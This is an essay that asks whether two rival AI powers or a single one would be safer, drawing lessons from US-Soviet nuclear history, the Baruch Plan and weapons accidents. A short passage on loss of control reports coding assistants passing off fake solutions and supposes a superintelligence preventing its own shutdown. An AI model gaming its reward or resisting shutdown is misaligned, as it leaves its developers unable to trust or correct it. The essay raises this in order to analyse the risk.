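# Two rival AI powers or one: what the US-Soviet nuclear arms race teaches about AI

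## What is being compared

Governments and companies in many countries are developing artificial intelligence (AI), but the United States and China are well ahead of the rest. Researchers in AI governance and international relations disagree about whether it would be safer for two rival powers to stay near the front together or for one to pull far ahead. Much of the argument draws on the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union, two countries that spent four decades building weapons that could have destroyed them both. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reports no consensus on whether AI far beyond human ability is imminent, or on whether a race for it could end in human extinction, in one actor's total dominance, or only in ordinary economic competition.

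### Two powers or one

In a bipolar competition, two states are far ahead of all others and close enough to each other that either could lead. *Why the race to AI dominance has echoes of the Cold War* (Al Majalla, 2026) points out that France, Britain, China, India, Israel and South Africa all developed nuclear weapons during the Cold War, yet the world stayed bipolar. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal calls the present AI world bipolar on the same reasoning. He adds that private firms, not governments, do most of the leading work in AI, a complication that the nuclear case lacked.

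A single AI superpower is a state, or a bloc acting as one, whose lead in AI no rival can close or offset. Some writers call this unipolar dominance. It requires much more than being ahead, but it is not quite the same as a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to let its holder overcome all opposition if it chose to. The political scientist James Fearon illustrates the difference in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that roughly matches people across most cognitive tasks.) Fearon argues that even a state with enormous AI-driven economic and military advantages could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer. If he is right, a country could have the world's only superhuman AI and still have to bargain with a rival that has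 nuclear-armed submarines.

There are at least three ways to get from two powers to one.

Once AI systems do much of the work of AI research, each generation helps build the next, and progress may speed up sharply, which is usually called an intelligence explosion. A small head start could then become a large advantage. Suppose one state is six months ahead and both improve at the same rate. The leader is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower if capability doubles every year, but 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. However, the follower can steal from the leader. In a chapter in Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, says the leading companies are far from ready to keep out sophisticated state hackers, so other states will by default not be far behind.

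A rival can also drop out of the race because it collapses, as the Soviet Union did, or because the leader obstructs it. The leader could withhold advanced chips, launch cyberattacks or even bomb data centres. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over what looks like harmless research. They are less sure that either country would hold back if it could see the other's AI improving explosively.

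The rivals could also merge their efforts. Rendall and colleagues list proposals to concentrate advanced AI research in an international monopoly, modelled on American plans of 1946 for atomic energy. In principle, nobody loses in this version, so it is very different from a world in which one superpower prevailed through sabotage and now faces a resentful neighbour with an intact arsenal. People arguing for or against "one power" often switch between these routes without saying so.

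### Why safety can cost speed

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models of the day. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons about AI from nuclear history, uses the term for models that could have dangerous capabilities. Superintelligence is hypothetical AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual tasks. Segal reports that many leaders of frontier companies think it could be three to five years away, and that other researchers are more sceptical.

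Loss of control means AI systems acting against their developers' intentions in ways that people can no longer correct. Developers train these systems by rewarding results that score well, but the score only approximates what the developers want. A capable system may find a way to score well without doing what they intended. Brundage notes, for instance, that coding assistants sometimes produce something that passes for a solution but isn't one. In a weak system, this is a nuisance that someone eventually notices and fixes. A superintelligence might anticipate the fix and prevent it, since being shut down would keep it from achieving almost any goal it had. Nobody knows how likely this is. Rendall and colleagues take the danger very seriously, but they quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, which concluded that one can't be extremely confident either that the risk is large or that it is zero.

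Safety investment is the time, money, computing power and speed that a developer gives up to lower the risk of accident, misuse or loss of control. The lost speed ties safety to competition. Suppose two projects have identical computers, and progress depends only on computing power. If the careful project gives a fifth of its machines to safety research and the careless one gives none, the careful project will need fifteen months for work that takes the other twelve. It can still finish first if it has a four-month lead, but not if its lead is only two months.

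Real development is less clear-cut, since some safety work also improves the product, but there are signs of the same pressure. Brundage observes that outside testing of new frontier models had shrunk by 2025 to between a few days and a few weeks, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held a finished model back for many months. He grants that better testing methods explain part of the change, but argues that they can't explain all of it, because companies kept releasing models with faults that they knew about or could easily have found. He also points to the published policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, each of which left room to relax safeguards if competitors did. This evidence concerns rival firms, most of them in the same country, and doesn't show whether rival states behave the same way.

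### Five outcomes

"Safer" can mean several things, and a good deal of confusion comes from adding them together. The comparison between two powers and one uses five outcomes:

1. Safety investment, as defined above.
2. Accidents, from ordinary malfunctions up to loss of control. More investment need not mean fewer of them. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which safety work can raise the total risk, because it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner.
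3. War between the powers, including war during the period in which one of them is pulling ahead.
4. Abuse of power by the winner, against other countries or against its own people. Rendall and colleagues remark that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators inside the United States.
5. How long the arrangement lasts. This one cuts both ways, since a durable tyranny is worse than a brief one.

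A world can do well on one of these and badly on another. A single superpower with no competitor can test its systems for as long as it likes, but nobody outside could stop it from turning them on its critics. Two powers that can each ruin the other may keep the peace for decades while both skimp on testing. A world with one superpower may be free of great-power war once it exists, but the few years before it may be very dangerous, when the losing side can see what is coming. It is also uncertain how long either world would last. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to let many actors build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run, which would erode both a monopoly and a duopoly.

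### Terms from nuclear strategy

A security dilemma is a situation in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make another less safe, and so provoke a response. For example, a driver who buys a heavy car for protection makes people in small cars slightly less safe, and some of them then buy heavy cars too. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, contrasts this with bars on a window, which alarm only burglars. But a navy big enough to guard a country's shipping lanes also threatens every other state with a coast. Jervis thought that the dilemma is most severe when a state could not survive a mistake. His example is the American debate over whether to rush the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme believed that the country could tolerate a Soviet lead, while its advocates thought that such a lead made catastrophe all but certain. Much of the disagreement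 about racing to superintelligence is similarly about whether a country could tolerate a rival's lead.

Crisis stability is the absence of a strong incentive to strike first when war seems close. A bank run is a similar situation without that stability. Depositors who have nothing against the bank rush to withdraw because they expect others to, and latecomers may get nothing. Deposit insurance removes the reason to withdraw before others do. Schelling (1958) studied the military version in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*. He asked whether two rational players' fear of each other's fears could turn a small initial chance of attack into a large one.

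Arms-race stability is the absence of a strong incentive to build more or faster in peacetime. It resembles a concert with steep seating, where nobody gains by standing up. On flat ground, one person stands to see better, the row behind has to stand too, and soon everybody is standing with the same view as before. *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* (Acton 2013) treats crisis stability and arms-race stability as the same phenomenon over different timescales. A state that fears its weapons are vulnerable can fire them within minutes, put them on alert within hours or days, move them to better positions over months, or build more over years. Some of these steps create new risks. For example, dispersing mobile missiles protects them from attack but makes an accidental launch more likely.

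Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with devastating force after absorbing a first attack. In the Cold War, missile submarines provided this ability. When both sides have it, neither can gain by attacking first, and *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* presents this mutual vulnerability as the core of what the early strategists meant by stability. The essay also shows that Schelling, the thinker most associated with stability, did not always give stabilising advice. In 1961 he was advising President Kennedy to plan for using nuclear weapons in a "war of nerve" over Berlin.

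In an arms race, two rivals each build up their capabilities in response to the other. According to Hatz, scholars tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology used across the economy, although a narrower race in military AI could take place within it. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. A preventive attack is one made now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step, such as a hotline between capitals, that lowers the risk of misunderstanding without limiting anyone's capabilities.

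### The nuclear rivalry in outline

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan the next month. Its monopoly ended in August 1949 with the first Soviet test. In 1962 the Soviet Union placed missiles in Cuba, and the two powers came close to war that October. Acton traces the deployment partly to the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev learning early that year that Washington had examined a first-strike plan in the summer of 1961. In 1972 the two powers agreed to restrict missile defences and cap the number of long-range launchers. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 abolished a class of land-based missiles, though the United States later withdrew from it (Arbatov 2019). In 1990 the two governments agreed to define strategic stability as the absence of incentives for a first nuclear strike. Trenin (2019), in *Strategic Stability in the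 Changing World*, thinks conditions have changed too much for that definition to be adequate. In 1991 they signed a treaty to reduce their long-range arsenals, and in December of that year the Soviet Union dissolved.

### The kinds of evidence

Nuclear history shows how real leaders made decisions under the threat of nuclear war. Its main limit is that it offers only one such rivalry, so we can't know how much the two sides avoided war by design and how much by luck. The technologies also differ, since AI is digital, hard to detect, and built by private companies. Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful because we can learn from finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

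Theory and statistics from international relations extend the comparison to other centuries and rivalries. But the sample is small, because history contains few systems with exactly one or two dominant powers, and no two of them are much alike.

Formal models of AI races make every assumption explicit and show what follows from it, including consequences nobody guessed, but not whether the assumptions are true. Cold War analysts built elaborate models of nuclear exchanges from quantities they could measure, such as missile accuracy and silo hardness. These models left out panic, bad advice and poor communication, which Acton considers just as relevant to a decision to strike.

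Laboratory experiments and war games put people, or sometimes AI models, into a simulated race and record what they do, but the players know nobody will die.

The AI competition between the United States and China is the only evidence about the actual rivals and technology. It covers a few years, all before superintelligence, and the motives on both sides are in dispute.

That leaves arguments that reason directly from nuclear strategy to AI. Like formal models and war games, they can address situations that have never occurred. But they seldom state every assumption the way a model does, and they produce no record of what players did, so their errors are hard to find. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that a fast and fairly open race to AGI would be safer than a slow one, because states misjudge each other during a long, murky approach. Brundage argues in the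 next chapter that the danger comes from the speed. No event so far has settled which of them is right.

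## What the United States did when it had no equal

The United States has twice had no equal. Between 1945 and 1949 it was the only country with atomic bombs, and after the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991 no other country could match its conventional forces. Neither period fits the definition of a single superpower exactly. The Soviet army was far stronger on the ground in Europe in the 1940s, and Russia kept enough nuclear weapons after 1991 to destroy the United States. But they are the closest precedents, and writers on AI use both. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has described the prize for winning the AI race as an "eternal 1991". AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025) quotes the phrase and dismisses the idea as a mirage.

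### A small arsenal

The United States was not mass-producing atomic bombs when it attacked Hiroshima, although President Harry Truman's statement on the bombing gave the impression that it was. According to American Foreign Relations' *Deterrence*, more bombs would not have been ready for some time if Japan had not surrendered after Nagasaki, and after the surrender the priority was getting soldiers home. The yearly totals of nuclear weapons that the Department of Energy published in 1993 are lower than those in Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*.

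| Year | American bombs, Department of Energy | American bombs, Gartner |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |

The official series is probably the better one, since it comes from the government that built the bombs. It also includes the number built each year, which rose from 4 in 1947 to 43 in 1948. So the United States was building bombs faster while it had no nuclear rival, although it expected one soon.

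### The argument for preventive war

Some American officers wanted to attack the Soviet Union while it was still weak. They reasoned that no defence could stop every bomber, so the only reliable protection was to destroy the enemy's aircraft and factories first. General Orvil Anderson, the main author of an official report on the bombing of Japan, argued that this was self-defence because an enemy who builds a force for America's eventual destruction has already committed an act of war, a definition that would cover many arms programmes.

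*Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) traces the idea of preventive war through secret papers and public speeches. In December 1947 a board under Karl Compton, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reported on the atomic tests at Bikini in the Pacific. It recommended that the country redefine aggression so that the armed forces could strike before an enemy did serious damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who headed the armed services, agreed that Truman should consider this and bracketed the relevant paragraphs for him. James Forrestal, the Secretary of Defense, explained in a covering letter that this would require a law making it the president's duty to order atomic "retaliation" to prevent an attack, though retaliation normally follows one. Admiral Ralph Ofstie, who had served on the board, went further in a classified memo of April 1948 and strongly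 advocated a preventive war fought largely with nuclear weapons.

An Air Force journal published articles in favour of striking first in 1947 and 1948. Dialogue Review also lists two civilians as advocates, the mathematician John von Neumann and the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned against nuclear weapons. But the two boldest calls by officials in Gentile's account came in 1950, after the monopoly had ended. That August, Francis Matthews, the Secretary of the Navy, said in Boston that the country should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". Anderson recommended preventive war in an interview soon afterwards, and the Air Force's chief of staff, General Hoyt Vandenberg, removed him as commandant of the Air War College.

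Gentile probably counts too many people as advocates of preventive war. The strategist Bernard Brodie, whom he quotes, remembered it as a live issue only among "a very small but earnest minority". Gentile also uses the term for hitting an enemy who is already preparing to attack, which strategists usually call pre-emption. The Bikini board's proposal was closer to pre-emption, whereas Ofstie and Anderson wanted preventive war in the usual sense.

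### Why it did not happen

Truman wasn't part of that minority. He wrote in his memoirs, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." CrimeReads reports that he had ordered the use of atomic bombs once and kept telling officials he never wanted to do so again. He gave this as his reason for believing that a civilian commission should have charge of the weapons. Gentile warns that Truman's memoirs read the later doctrine of deterrence back into the 1940s, when American planners were mostly thinking about how to win a war. Even a president with no scruples, though, would have had several reasons to hesitate.

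First, the United States had too few bombs. In May 1949, the Harmon Report, a study for the Joint Chiefs, estimated that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry. It predicted that public morale would not collapse and that the bombing might even make the population more willing to fight.

The Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe, and by 1948 American planners hoped at best to retreat in good order and hold the Rhine. A preventive war would therefore have begun with the loss of a large part of the territory it was meant to protect. The allies had reason to object, and the United States needed them because its early plans had bombers flying from bases in Britain, Egypt and India. American opinion was another obstacle. Gentile describes a strong national ideal of never striking first, which made officials cryptic even when they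 favoured an attack. Vandenberg dismissed Anderson partly because his remarks had terrified the public.

Most of these reasons concern the danger and harm of attacking, and they may not apply to AI. Dialogue Review describes a hypothetical state that could instantly disarm every other country without killing anyone. That state would have no opposing army to fear and much less to be ashamed of. Truman's example is reassuring about that case only if his moral objection would have been enough by itself to stop him, and we can't tell, because he never had the option of winning with so little risk or killing.

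### Berlin and Eastern Europe

Truman had expected the bomb to bring a great geopolitical advantage, according to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*. Such an advantage is hard to find in Eastern Europe. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress, notes that Bulgaria became a Communist people's republic in September 1946, Czechoslovakia in June 1948 and Hungary in August 1949. Wu concludes that the bomb was too destructive for the United States to use to influence such changes.

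In mid-1948, the Soviet Union blockaded the western sectors of Berlin, although it had no atomic bomb and the United States had several dozen. The Western powers supplied the city by air instead of forcing the roads open, and the Soviet Union lifted the blockade in May 1949, mostly because of the airlift. Fear of atomic war may help explain why Soviet forces let the transport planes through, but it didn't stop the Soviet Union from starting the blockade.

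The monopoly did provide cheap defence. Wu describes the bomb as a stand-in for the large army that the United States was sending home. The monopoly may also have made Stalin more cautious. Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified documents on the first Soviet test, writes that having his own bomb emboldened Stalin to support North Korea's invasion of the South. However, the historian he quotes says that Stalin had become more confident in the strength of the whole Communist bloc, and the Communists had also just won the civil war in China.

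The monopoly pushed Stalin to build his own bomb, which Truman didn't want. Stalin saw Hiroshima as a move against the Soviet Union, and that same month he launched a crash programme.

### The Baruch Plan

The United States also offered to give the monopoly up, on conditions. In March 1946, a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department endorsed a scheme by a panel of advisers that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. An international authority would own the dangerous parts of the atomic industry everywhere. Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old adviser to presidents, presented an amended version to the United Nations on 14 June. His speech, which Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces, set out the following terms:

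1. The authority would survey the world's uranium and thorium and bring them under its control.
2. It would own and run every plant that made dangerous quantities of bomb material, and spread these plants around the world.
3. It alone could do research on atomic explosives, so that it would know enough to recognise cheating.
4. Countries could do harmless work, such as making radioactive tracers, under licence and inspection.
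5. Violators would face swift punishment, and none of the five great powers could veto it.
6. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over the rest of its knowledge.

The second term was meant to make verification easier. With only the authority allowed to run such plants, any national plant would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to work out what it was for.

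The fifth was Baruch's main change. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* explains that the Acheson group had left enforcement out to avoid suggesting distrust of the Soviet Union. Baruch thought there would be no time for debate. He estimated that a country that seized one of the authority's plants could have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

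Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. According to the newspaper report *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, under his plan countries would outlaw atomic weapons, destroy existing stocks within three months and pass laws against violations within six. Measures to check compliance would come only after that, and the veto would stay.

Each side had a sound reason to reject the other's order of steps. Gromyko's would have required the United States to destroy its counterweight to the Soviet army and trust Stalin not to build any bombs. Baruch's would have required the Soviet Union to hand over its uranium and stop its bomb programme while the United States kept its bombs, perhaps for years, until it was satisfied with the controls. If the system then broke down, only the Americans would know how to build a bomb. The Soviet Union could also expect to lose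 any vote on punishment, because most United Nations members sided with Washington.

Better terms probably would not have produced a deal. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables from late 1946 in which Stalin approved a proposal for international inspection. A scientific adviser had complained that the Soviet delegation seemed to oppose verification altogether, so the change may have been mainly for show. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb. But American officials never considered concessions on the plan as a whole either, and *Time* reported that Baruch's inflexibility annoyed even Britain and Canada. The United Nations commission approved the plan by ten votes to none in December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council meant the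 vote had no effect.

One lesson researchers have drawn for AI, Hatz reports, is that rivals are unlikely to see a proposal as fair if it locks in one nation's lead. The Baruch Plan was more generous than that, because it would eventually have ended the American monopoly. But the United States would have kept its advantage until every other country had given up the chance to catch up.

### The end of the monopoly

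The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949 and told nobody. Burr's documents show how the Americans found out. On 3 September, an Air Force weather plane flew from Japan to Alaska with filters for catching radioactive dust, and technicians found traces on them with a Geiger counter. The detection system's 111 earlier alerts had all had natural causes, so the Air Force sent up more planes to check. It also alerted Britain, which collected its own samples, and the Navy examined rainwater gathered in Alaska and Washington. Chemists analysed the debris and concluded that it came from a plutonium bomb exploded in the last days of August. Truman announced the news on 23 September. This probably stunned the Soviet leaders, who didn't know that the detection system existed. Its routine patrol flights had begun only that spring, so an earlier test might well have gone unnoticed.

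American intelligence had not expected a Soviet bomb so soon. In 1945, according to *Winning and Losing the Nuclear Peace*, most experts thought that the Soviet Union would need four or five years, which turned out to be right. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, and Vannevar Bush, who had overseen wartime research, thought it would need about twenty. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) shows that the CIA's estimates got worse over time. In October 1946 it expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 it considered mid-1953 the most probable date, and it repeated that estimate, which was almost four years too late, five days before the test.

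The analysts' main mistake was to believe, based on pre-war geological surveys, that the Soviet Union had too little usable uranium ore. There was good evidence against this. In January 1947 a source at a chemical works in the Soviet zone of Germany reported that it was shipping thirty tons of very pure calcium a month, when the whole United States made three to five tons a year. The only use for so much pure calcium was to make uranium metal, and the shipments were enough to make up to sixty tons of the metal a month. The analysts saw these figures but preferred their own estimate of the ore. They also made too little allowance for espionage, which Burr says saved the Soviet Union a year or two.

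The error may have done some good, since a government that thinks it has until 1953 has less reason to attack in 1949. But an AI leader might also misjudge how far behind its rival is, and the Modern War Institute doubts that anything like the air filters will reveal when a rival first deploys superintelligence. According to Hatz, Toby Ord, a philosopher who works on existential risk, thinks key ideas would leak from an AI project even under the security of the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. If so, a developer that puts off its safety work until just before the end can't count on its lead to provide the time.

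The next American lead was even shorter. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* quotes the CIA's historians, who count nine months between the first American hydrogen bomb test and the Soviet test that followed in August 1953. That count understates the American lead a little, because the Soviet Union didn't test a bomb of the more powerful two-stage design until 1955.

### After 1991

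The second period began with disarmament. The United States had 22,217 warheads when the Berlin Wall fell in late 1989 and 3,748 in September 2023, according to the NNSA, the agency that maintains them. Most of the reduction came by 2009, when the stockpile was down to 5,113 (Pentagon fact sheet *Increasing Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile*, 2010). The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* dates the end of new production to 1990. Dismantling old warheads was slower. The NNSA (2021) counts 11,683 dismantled between fiscal years 1994 and 2020, but only 711 in the last three of those years.

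These cuts suggest that a state with no rival building against it will let its arsenal shrink. They don't show that a single superpower disarms by itself, because Russia was cutting too, partly under treaties that bound both countries.

The Nunn-Lugar programme is a better example of a country using its lead to improve safety. When the Soviet Union broke up, it left long-range nuclear weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, and nobody was sure that the new governments could guard them. In late 1991, Congress passed a law sponsored by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, which let the Defense Department spend up to $400 million in the first year to help move, store and destroy them. By the end of 1996 the other three states had sent all their warheads to Russia. American money also paid for cutting up missiles and submarines, and for better security around bomb material. The programme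 cost well under one per cent of the defence budget, and it protected Americans as much as anyone. It is hard to imagine Moscow letting American engineers into its missile bases in 1983, when the two countries were still rivals.

In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave notice that the United States would leave the 1972 ABM Treaty, which limited missile defences, and the withdrawal took effect in June 2002. The treaty restricted the defences he wanted against smaller states with missiles, and Russia was too weak to stop him from leaving it. Russia responded by renouncing START II, an agreement that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. It later began developing new weapons, including Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone. The Modern War Institute attributes Poseidon partly to Russian fears that its deterrent may no longer be credible.

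The United States also fought often. It led the coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait in early 1991, some months before the Soviet Union dissolved. It bombed Serbia in 1999 without the Security Council's approval, invaded Afghanistan after the attacks of 11 September 2001, invaded Iraq in 2003 and joined the bombing of Libya in 2011. Iraq is the closest of these to what Anderson had wanted. The Bush administration argued that it had to act before Iraqi weapons programmes became more dangerous, and investigators later found no stockpiles of the weapons in question. None of these opponents had nuclear weapons or an army that could seriously threaten an American ally in return, except perhaps Iraq in 1991. (Scholars disagree about whether dominance itself makes such wars more likely.)

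### What two periods of one country can show

In the 1940s, the United States did little with its nuclear lead, either to make the world safer or to coerce other countries. It made one serious offer of international control, on terms that suited it, and having the bomb won it few concessions from Stalin. After 1991, it paid to secure the former Soviet Union's nuclear weapons, and it attacked several weaker countries. The obvious explanation for the change is that it had held back from opponents who could hurt it badly. If so, American restraint in 1948 is a poor guide to what a state would do with a decisive strategic advantage. But the presidents, the public mood and the enemies also changed in the more than half a century between Truman and the invasion of Iraq, and those changes may explain some of the difference.

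The nuclear monopoly lasted four years, because a rival with good scientists and spies could copy the bomb. American conventional superiority lasted for decades, because it rested on an economy that Russia couldn't copy. A lead in AI might resemble either one. If it consists mainly of algorithms and trained models, which people can steal, the nuclear monopoly is probably the better guide. If it depends on enormous numbers of chips and power stations, it could last longer, though a fast enough intelligence explosion would make both precedents irrelevant.

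We can't learn much about loss of control from either period. An atomic bomb can explode by accident, but it doesn't pursue goals of its own, so Truman never had to decide whether to give up part of his lead to keep the technology under control. Both periods also involve the same democracy, the United States. Stalin never had a monopoly, and it would be reckless to assume that he would have used one as Truman did.

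## Safety and near misses in the two-power nuclear race

In the late 1940s the United States stored the plutonium or uranium cores of its atomic bombs separately until a crew was preparing to use the weapon. A bomb without its core could fall from an aeroplane and burn with no risk of a nuclear explosion. By 1961 American bombers were flying day and night with complete hydrogen bombs on board. Competition with the Soviet Union explains much, but not all, of this change. The early bombs had removable cores partly for technical reasons, and the Air Force kept using bombs of this kind for several years after the American nuclear monopoly ended.

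### Always and never

Governments want nuclear weapons always to work when the leader gives the order and never to go off otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver named this the always/never dilemma. Scott Sagan, who studies how organisations handle nuclear weapons, argues that American commanders "have been asked to do the impossible" (quoted in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*). They had to be ready to hit a huge variety of Soviet targets at a moment's notice, at any time.

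Safeguards against accidental explosions can also make a bomb less likely to work in war. Suppose a bomb can explode only if a switch closes. The switch sticks open one time in a hundred in war and closes by itself in one crash in a thousand. Using three such switches in a row cuts the chance of an accidental explosion to one in a billion per crash, provided that they fail independently, but raises the share of duds from 1 per cent to about 3 per cent. An officer who expects a Soviet attack next month will worry more about the duds than one who expects peace.

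### The bomber gap and the missile gap

American officers expected an attack, partly because their estimates of Soviet weapons were wrong. Their intelligence services had expected the first Soviet bomb almost four years later than it came, but in the 1950s they twice overestimated Soviet strength. At an air show in Moscow in 1955, Western observers counted far more long-range bombers than they had thought existed, probably because the same aircraft flew past more than once. Analysts assumed that Soviet factories would build as many bombers as they could. They assumed much the same about intercontinental missiles after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957.

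| Soviet weapon | American estimate | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range bombers | Up to about 800 by 1960 (estimate of 1956) | Fewer than 200 |
| Intercontinental missiles | Up to 500 by 1961 or 1962 (estimate of 1958) | 4 in 1961 |

In 1956, Congress responded to the bomber gap, a supposed Soviet lead in bombers, by giving the Air Force about $900 million more than President Dwight Eisenhower had asked for. U-2 spy planes began flying over the Soviet Union that summer and found few bombers on the airfields. John F. Kennedy then campaigned for president in 1960 on the missile gap, a supposed Soviet lead in missiles. According to The American Prospect (1994), a 1961 intelligence estimate found only four Soviet intercontinental missiles in place, all on low alert at a test site. The same article puts the US total at 185 that autumn. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear adviser quoted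 in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, put the US total at about forty, which is probably closer to the number that crews could have fired. Even by his count, the United States had about ten times as many intercontinental missiles as the Soviet Union.

The United States kept building after it learned the truth about Soviet forces. It had deployed more than a thousand intercontinental missiles by 1967, because its planners were guarding against what the Soviet Union might build next. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's Secretary of Defense, admitted that year that better information about Soviet plans would have led to a smaller American arsenal. The Soviet Union then built the missiles the planners had feared, and overtook the American missile force around 1970. The American stockpile peaked in 1967 at 31,255 warheads of all kinds,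 and the Soviet one in 1986 at roughly 40,000.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argues that the mistaken sprint brought forward the day when a president would have only minutes to respond to a warning. The difference may have been small, since the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile before the United States had a working one. The effect on safety is clearer. If Soviet missiles could destroy American bombers on their runways half an hour after launch, the United States had to keep some bombers in the air. Fear of a Soviet missile force that did not exist was therefore one reason hydrogen bombs were flying over North Carolina in January 1961.

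The Bulletin's article warns that a country can fake advances in AI more easily than it could fake missiles, which might tempt a rival into a costly effort to match them. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, also compares today's AI competition with the nuclear race around 1960, and sees the comparison as a reason to move quickly to arms control.

### Hydrogen bombs in the air

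Keeping bombers ready for instant use required a new kind of weapon, the "sealed-pit" bomb, in which the nuclear material sat permanently inside the high explosive that would set it off. These bombs entered the arsenal in the late 1950s. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) collects secret papers on what officials thought of the risk. The Joint Chiefs of Staff called it negligible, and an officer told Eisenhower in August 1958 that the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion "approaches zero". But Lewis Strauss, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, warned that even if only the ordinary explosive went off in a crash, it would scatter plutonium over the surroundings.

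Sandia, the laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, studied the risk of accidental detonation in 1959. The study's main author, a young physicist named Carl Carlson, had to extract accident records from reluctant armed services. He put the risk of a spontaneous detonation, leaving out human error, at one in a hundred million. He accepted that useful weapons could not be perfectly safe, so safety was a matter of "playing percentages". In his argument, the rivalry with the Soviet Union was the reason for keeping bombs ready, but it also gave the armed services selfish reasons to prevent accidents. Carlson pointed out that an explosion could cause a public outcry that would cripple American readiness, or that somebody might mistake it for the start of a war.

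On 24 January 1961, a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell out. The Christian Science Monitor's *How a Cold War nuke almost exploded in North Carolina* puts the power of one at 260 times that of the bombs dropped on Japan. The breakup pulled out safety pins that a crew would normally remove on purpose, and both bombs began their arming sequences. One opened its parachute and completed nearly all the steps, but it didn't explode because a cockpit switch was still set to "safe". The other fell without a parachute, so its high-voltage battery never activated. The impact with the ground turned its switch to "armed" but also broke the switch's contacts.

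Sandia reported a few weeks later that the switch on the first bomb had worked as intended, but McNamara said that the country had escaped a nuclear explosion "by the slightest margin of chance". Parker Jones, a Sandia safety engineer who reviewed the case eight years later, concluded that this type of bomb had never been safe enough for airborne alert. The same kind of switch had failed in other incidents. Goldsboro also shows the problem with multiplying small probabilities, as in the example of the three switches. Multiplying assumes that the safeguards fail independently, but one event defeated most of them at once.

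The flights continued for another seven years. In January 1966, a B-52 collided with its tanker over Palomares in Spain, killing seven airmen. The high explosive in at least two of the bomber's four bombs blew up and scattered plutonium, as Strauss had predicted, and another bomb lay on the seabed until April. In January 1968, a B-52 that had caught fire crashed on the ice near Thule in Greenland, where all four of its bombs broke apart. The military then ended airborne alert. By that time the United States needed the flights less, because its 41 missile submarines gave it a secure second-strike capability. This suggests that how vulnerable the rivals feel may affect safety as much as how many of them there are.

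The crashes also led to more safety investment. A review in the late 1960s set a maximum risk of one in a million per year for an accidental nuclear explosion anywhere in an arsenal of ten thousand weapons. Sandia developed designs with passive features that would keep a bomb inert in a fire or crash, and Weaver, an engineer there, describes how these features let designers claim this level of safety without nuclear tests. But the money and attention came mostly after accidents. In his insider's history, *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, Stevens (2001) recalls that staff treated weapon delivery dates as absolute requirements and, as far as he knew, never missed one. He was proud of this and doesn't say that anybody skimped on safety to achieve it, but for most of the period nobody had a comparable deadline for making the weapons safe.

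### Coded locks

A permissive action link is a lock that stops a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters the right code. The idea gained support after members of Congress toured bases in Europe in 1960 and found American bombs on allied aircraft under very light guard. The National Security Archive reports that Kennedy doubted whether the arrangement was legal, and that he stopped sending weapons to the allies until there were plans to fit locks.

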